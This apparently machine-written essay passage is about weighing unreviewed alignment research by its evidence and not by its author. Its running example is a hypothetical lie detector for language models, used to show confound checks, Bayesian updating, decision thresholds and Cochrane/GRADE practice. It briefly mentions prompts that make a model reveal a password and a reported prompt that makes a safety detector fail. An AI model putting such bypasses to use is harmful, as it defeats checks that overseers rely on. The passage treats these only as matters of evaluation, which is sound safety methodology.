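The ratios are guesses until someone tests a check on claims already known to be sound or unsound. If the check passes 20% of unsound claims instead of 10%, the 59% falls to 41%, so it is better to try a few plausible values than to report one precise figure.

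### One post, with and without a lab's name

Suppose the lie detector's author is a newcomer using a pseudonym. The author tested the detector on 1,000 statements, half of them lies, from an open model with 8 billion parameters, and it classified 95% correctly. The post links to the code and data. The author concludes that the detector reads the model's own sense of what is true, and that AI companies should use it to decide whether new models are safe to release. Someone at one of these companies wants to know whether to take this seriously.

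1. **Separate the claims.** The post makes three. The detector scored 95%, it responds to lying and not to something else, and companies can rely on it for new models.
2. **Spend ten minutes on a quick check.** The references exist, and one example works as described.
3. **Rerun the code.** The result is 95% again, which settles the claim about the score.
4. **Look for a giveaway.** A crude rule that calls every long statement a lie gets 71%, so length could explain part of the score. The assessor picks out 400 statements in pairs of equal length, one true and one false. The detector gets 88% of these right, with a 95% interval from 85 to 91%.
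5. **Use new statements.** A colleague who hasn't seen the originals collects 300 more from the same model, also half lies and matched for length. The detector gets 84%.
6. **Try another model.** The assessor trains and tests the detector on a different open model, where it gets 66%. Guessing would get 50%.
7. **Read the argument about new models.** The author gives no reason to expect the detector to keep working, and the 66% is a reason to doubt it.

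The assessor can put a rough probability on the claim that the detector responds to lying in the original model. If the probability starts at 15% and passing the length test has a likelihood ratio of 8, it rises to 59%. Passing the test on new statements should have a smaller ratio, because a giveaway that the length test didn't rule out, such as an odd choice of topics, might also be present in the new statements. If a sound claim would pass this second test 90% of the time, and an unsound claim that had passed the first would pass it 30% of the time, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises to 81%.

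That still doesn't make the detector useful for deciding on a release. Suppose a new model lies in 1% of its answers, and the detector is right 84% of the time for both lies and true answers. In 10,000 answers it would catch 84 of the 100 lies, but it would also flag 1,584 true answers, so only about one flag in twenty would mark an actual lie. The assessor might conclude that the finding about the original model is probably right, that researchers should try the detector, and that nobody should base a release decision on it.

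Suppose the same post appears under the name of a well-known AI company, with the same code and data. The starting probability rises from 15% to 21%, and multiplying through the two tests gives 86% instead of 81%. Even this increase probably overstates how much the name should matter, because one reason to trust an experienced lab researcher is that they would probably have checked for a giveaway like length, and the assessor has now done that.

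None of the seven steps should change. The longer statements are still more often lies, the second model still gives 66%, and the argument about new models still has a gap. An assessor who skipped the length test for the company's result would have believed the 95%.

If the post comes from the company, the assessor should also ask how many models its researchers tried and whether it has published all the results, because the company would benefit from a cheap safety test. The company may be able to run the detector on its most capable models, which the newcomer can't do. To keep the name from influencing the rest of the assessment, a colleague could remove it from the post, and the assessor could write down a verdict before learning who the author is.

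### Matching confidence to the decision

Whether 81% is enough depends on what happens if the claim turns out to be false. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a sound claim and $C$ the cost of acting on an unsound one. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is sound, acting is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

A researcher might lose two days by trying a detector that doesn't work, but save twenty if it does. Trying it is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 2/22, or 9%, so even a detector from an untested post, at 15%, is worth trying. If a company wants to replace an existing safety test with the detector, a mistake might do fifty times as much harm as the switch would do good. The threshold is then 50/51, or 98%, and the assessor's 81% is far too low. This assumes the company must decide immediately. If it can wait, another week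 of testing is usually better than acting on 81%.

A warning deserves a response even when it is much less likely to be right than a new method would have to be. Suppose a stranger reports that a certain prompt makes the company's lie detector fail. Trying the prompt takes an hour, and ignoring a true report could mean releasing an unsafe model, so the test is worth running even if only one such report in a hundred is right. If thousands of reports arrive, the company can reasonably ask for a script that demonstrates each problem, as the curl project does.

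### How medicine handles unpublished studies

Medical reviewers have had to decide for decades what to do with studies that never appeared in a journal. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, requires reviewers to include studies whatever their publication status unless they explicitly justify leaving them out (*Setting the eligibility criteria for including studies in the review*).

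Cochrane favors including unpublished studies in reviews because selective publication can make a treatment look better in journal articles than it is. The unpublished studies that reviewers find may not be typical either, but Cochrane considers that a smaller problem than excluding all of them.

Reviewers also have to look for this material. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* recommends searching reports, theses and conference abstracts, and writing to people who may know of unpublished work. Training slides from Cochrane (2021) add preprints to the list. Reviewers may change their inclusion criteria during a review if they explain why, but not because of what the studies found. People who survey alignment research could adopt the same rule and decide whether to include forum posts before they know which posts contradict their views.

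Some evidence suggests that including preprints is safe. Davidson (2024) compared trials posted as preprints during the pandemic with the later journal articles on them. The estimated effects were generally consistent, and no trial's main results or interpretation changed, although some articles added or dropped outcomes. Davidson concluded that using preprints may be reasonable in a fast-moving pandemic if reviewers check them for bias and incomplete reporting. The comparison doesn't show how reliable preprints are when they never become journal articles, because all of these did.

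Publication in a journal doesn't guarantee quality, because "predatory" journals charge authors fees and do little or no real reviewing. Rice, Skidmore and Cobey report in *Dealing with predatory journal articles captured in systematic reviews* that there is no agreed guidance on how to handle articles from these journals when they meet a systematic review's criteria.

#### The AACODS checklist

Librarians and reviewers call reports, theses and other material from outside commercial publishing "grey literature". Jess Tyndall's *AACODS Checklist* (2010) lists questions for judging it under six headings: authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Tyndall also advises appraising unpublished studies with the same tools as published ones.

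An anonymous forum author would do badly on the first question under authority, which is whether the author is "associated with a reputable organisation". Later questions cover other evidence of authority, such as earlier work in the field or citations by others. The same author could do well on accuracy, with a clear method and data that suit the research question, and on coverage, where the only question is whether the work states its limits.

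The checklist has no scoring formula, so a reader can start with accuracy and leave authority until last. This order seems better for alignment posts, because a reader who starts with the author's employer may not reach the method.

#### GRADE

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Cochrane lists five reasons for lowering the rating:

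- **Risk of bias.** The studies have flaws in their design or conduct.
- **Inconsistency.** Their results differ and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** They tested different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision.** They were too small to give a precise answer.
- **Publication bias.** Other results are probably missing.

Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance when an observational study finds an effect so large that bias is unlikely to explain it. The author's employer is not a reason to raise a rating, but the sponsor can be a reason to lower one, since a set of small studies all funded by industry is a typical sign of publication bias.

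Alignment would need its own starting levels, but the five reasons transfer well. Suppose the lie detector's evidence starts at high because it comes from a controlled experiment. The author chose the original statements and registered no plan in advance, so risk of bias lowers the rating to moderate for the claim about the original model. The rating for the post's other claim, about companies' newest models, drops further to low for inconsistency, because the results differed between two models. It then drops to very low for indirectness, because the evidence comes from small models and simple statements.

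Cochrane also explains that evidence can be strong without a comparison group when the outcome almost never happens spontaneously. A perforated colon is one such outcome, so a large series of typical patients can show with high certainty that colonoscopy sometimes causes it. Similarly, if a model never reveals a password in normal use, a few dozen transcripts in which it does so after a particular prompt are strong evidence that the prompt works.

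The ratings still involve judgment. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* warns that two people might reasonably rate the same evidence differently, and says the system's benefit is transparency. Cochrane requires reviewers to document their reasons, and ideally two people assess the evidence independently. Written reasons would be especially useful to an outside author, who can't reply to "we didn't find it convincing" without knowing the specific objection, such as "the statements differed in length".

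In medicine, Cochrane reviewers must search public trial registers, where they can find unpublished studies. Alignment has no such register, and forums don't list abandoned experiments, so anyone surveying the research would have to ask people directly. The medical rules also developed mainly for studies by professionals, and they are not evidence that amateurs' work is reliable.

### Citing, crediting and updating outside results

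Authors of surveys can include outside work without endorsing it if they label what people have checked. For the lie detector, the entry might read:

> This result comes from version 2 of a pseudonymous forum post, dated March 2026 and available as an archived copy. The experiment used one open model with 8 billion parameters. An independent assessor reran it (95%) and tested it on new statements (84%). It reached 66% on a second model. Nobody has tested it on a leading commercial model. This record was last updated in October 2026.

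An AI company's unreviewed report should get the same kind of label, including whether anyone outside the company has tested the result. The version and archived copy matter because forum authors can edit their posts. If the author also turns the post into a preprint and a workshop paper, the survey should count all three as one study.

Large surveys already commonly use outside reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges civil-society reviewers such as SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as well as companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These lists consist of organisations, so a person who belongs to none would need another way to contribute, such as a public call for missing evidence.

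Surveys also go out of date quickly. Cochrane requires reviewers to repeat their searches within the 12 months before publication, and lets them list new studies under "awaiting classification" until they can assess them. An alignment survey could use that category for untested posts that look relevant. Twelve months is a long time in AI, though, so a continually updated survey would suit the field better. Cochrane is adding a chapter on such "living" reviews to its handbook.

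A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Carlsmith notes that even a case built on experiments is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment about risk. If a company wants an outside method to support its case, it should first repeat the test on the system it plans to release. But it should answer an outside counterexample even if the author is anonymous. The case should also record which conclusions depend on which outside results, so that the company knows what to reconsider if a result fails.

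Funders often favour people who have already had grants, who then produce more work and attract more grants. Funders can break this cycle by paying for a test of a promising post before they know much about its author. The test result is better evidence about the work than a reference from someone the funder knows.

Companies that use an outside idea should cite the place where it first appeared, even if that was a forum post and a tidier academic paper came later. If the author uses a pseudonym, the company can credit the pseudonym. People who tested the idea should get credit too, including those who found that it didn't work.

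A company may also learn something that outsiders can't. If it tries the lie detector on an unreleased model and gets 55%, it should tell the author and publish the figure, along with as much about the model as it can reveal. Otherwise the survey will still list 84% and 66% as the latest results, and other companies may waste time repeating the test or, worse, not run it at all.
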